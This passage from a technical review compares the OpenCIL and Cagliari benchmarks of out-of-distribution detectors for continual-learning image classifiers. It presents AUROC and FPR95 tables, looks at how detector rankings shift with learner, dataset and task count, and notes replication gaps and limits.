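Choosing the most accurate learner and the detector with the highest AUROC on some other model would be a reasonable strategy if each contributed a fixed amount to the result. The difference between any two detectors would then be the same for every learner. OpenCIL's results on CIFAR-100 show how far this is from being true:

| Detector | iCaRL | BiC | WA | FOSTER |
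|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.8% | 66.7% | 70.5% | 71.7% |
| Energy | 70.4% | 69.8% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| ReAct | 68.8% | 70.6% | 74.9% | 76.2% |
| NNGuide | 72.1% | 68.7% | 75.6% | 75.9% |
| Relation | 64.4% | 65.5% | 76.1% | 72.2% |

Relation, which compares an input with stored training images, had the lowest AUROC of the nine direct detectors with iCaRL and BiC but the highest with WA. Switching from WA to the slightly more accurate FOSTER would lower Relation's AUROC from 76.1% to 72.2%, which is below that of plain energy with FOSTER.

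These interactions arise because the detectors depend on different properties of the network. Energy depends on the scale of the logits, ReAct on the range of the activations, and Relation on how the network represents the stored images. Continual learners change these properties in different ways, and can do so without changing which class has the largest logit. The good result of Mahalanobis distance with iCaRL in the Cagliari benchmark is another example of such an interaction.

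A detector's ranking also depends on the dataset. ReAct was the best direct detector for BiC and FOSTER on CIFAR-100, but the worst for all four learners on ImageNet-1K. With iCaRL, its AUROC on the far ImageNet-1K datasets was 49.2%, slightly worse than guessing.

The choice of measure can also change how detectors rank. With WA on ten tasks, Relation had the best AUROC of the nine direct detectors but also the highest FPR95, at 88.4%. The same combination had an FPR95 of about 77% on sequences of 5 and 20 tasks, so the ten-task figure may be unstable or contain an error.

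### Simple scores and extra training

The two studies differ on MSP. Gupta and colleagues count it among the four most reliable detectors, but in OpenCIL it ranks seventh or eighth out of nine for every learner on both datasets. This is partly because the studies compare MSP with different detectors. Gupta and colleagues include Mahalanobis distance and OpenMax, which depend on statistics that became outdated. OpenCIL instead includes NNGuide and Relation, which can use the current task's images and the buffer. The studies also use different OOD images.

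Energy and MaxLogit did well in both studies. In OpenCIL, energy had a higher AUROC than MSP in all eight cases, by 0.6 to 4.1 points. Its advantage is less clear at a strict threshold, since its FPR95 was worse than MSP's with three of the four learners on ImageNet-1K.

The studies also reach different conclusions about training-time methods, but both can be true because the methods they tested differ in what they train. In OpenCIL, Miao and colleagues train an extra head and leave the learner unchanged, and they report that trained heads often outperform direct detectors. Gupta and colleagues warn that training-time methods usually reduce accuracy, but the methods in their Cagliari benchmark change the training of the whole network.

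The gains in detection were modest in both studies. With ten tasks, AUROC across the six Cagliari learners rose by an average of 1.0 point with LogitNorm, 1.3 with Outlier Exposure and 2.4 with PixMix, although individual learners varied widely.

The advantage that OpenCIL reports for trained heads also depends on which detectors are compared. The average for direct detectors includes weak ones that a user could avoid. The average of the six trained heads is higher than the score for energy alone in only three of the eight cases. The best direct detector and the best trained head other than BER each win four cases.

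Averaged over all eight cases, the leading methods without BER are almost level:

| Method | Needs a trained head? | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NPOS | Yes | 70.9% |
| NNGuide | No | 70.7% |
| AugMix | Yes | 70.7% |
| GEN, a form of entropy score | No | 70.6% |
| ODIN | No | 70.5% |
| Energy | No | 70.1% |

BER averaged 72.4%. Its lead was small in each case but larger overall, because no competitor did consistently well with every learner and dataset. Miao and colleagues found the original training methods of NPOS and VOS difficult to apply to a separate head, so they combined the outliers from each with BER's energy loss. The results may therefore not show how well either method works in its original form.

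### The effect of more tasks

Longer task sequences usually lowered AUROC. In OpenCIL, going from 5 to 20 tasks reduced the average AUROC over all methods by 1.5 to 3.7 points on CIFAR-100 and by 5.2 to 7.9 points on ImageNet-1K. FPR95 rose for every learner on ImageNet-1K, but on CIFAR-100 it rose only for WA and fell slightly for the other three. The evidence that more tasks make detection worse is therefore stronger for AUROC than for FPR95.

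The preprint's summary table for 20 tasks on ImageNet-1K appears to contain a copying error. The rows labelled energy, MaxLogit, GEN and ReAct each match the results of the next detector in the more detailed tables. The overall trend barely changes, since AUROC averages recalculated from the detailed tables differ by no more than 0.2 points, but the detailed tables are the better source for comparing individual detectors.

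Two learners, iCaRL and BiC, appear in both studies. Both studies trained them on CIFAR-100 with the same type of network and buffer size, and tested them with MSP, so their results are the closest available to a replication:

| Learner | Tasks | AIA, Cagliari | AIA, OpenCIL | AUROC, Cagliari | AUROC, OpenCIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 5 | 62.9% | 62.7% | 67.7% | 68.4% |
| iCaRL | 10 | 57.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 67.8% |
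| iCaRL | 20 | 49.7% | 58.2% | 56.1% | 66.9% |
| BiC | 5 | 64.0% | 64.1% | 68.0% | 69.7% |
| BiC | 10 | 62.0% | 61.7% | 64.7% | 66.7% |
| BiC | 20 | 59.4% | 55.9% | 62.7% | 68.7% |

With five tasks, the two studies' accuracy figures agree to within 0.3 points. With 20, BiC leads iCaRL by 9.6 points in the Cagliari benchmark but trails it by 2.3 in OpenCIL. This reversal probably comes from differences in code, training settings or class order, since the OOD images are not used to measure accuracy and so cannot explain it. Even a large comparison of learners is therefore partly a comparison of particular implementations.

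The AUROC figures also differ because the Cagliari benchmark uses later classes as out-of-distribution data, while OpenCIL uses external datasets. Between 5 and 20 tasks, iCaRL's AUROC fell by 11.5 points in the Cagliari benchmark and by 1.5 points in OpenCIL. Forgetting may affect the detection of later classes more because they resemble the known classes more closely. But iCaRL also lost much more accuracy in the Cagliari benchmark, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

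### Limits and current status

Both studies trained small image classifiers from scratch, so their rankings may not hold for pre-trained networks or for other kinds of data, such as malware. For example, MSP had a much higher AUROC on CIFAR-100 with the pre-trained, prompt-based learner of Udayangani and colleagues than with any of the six continual learners in the Cagliari table, though the pre-training data may explain part of the gap.

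The Cagliari results come from one dataset, and each study averaged its results over only three runs. OpenCIL's tables give no standard deviations, so it is hard to tell whether the many differences of less than a point are real.

Miao and colleagues published the journal version of OpenCIL in *Pattern Recognition* and have released their datasets and code. The Cagliari preprint of December 2025 was under review at the *International Journal of Computer Vision*, and Gupta and colleagues promised to release their code once the journal accepted the paper. As of October 2026, the Cagliari study does not appear to have been published in a journal, and no one appears to have independently replicated either benchmark. Udayangani and colleagues tested some of the same familiarity scores, but on prompt-based learners rather than the combinations in either study.
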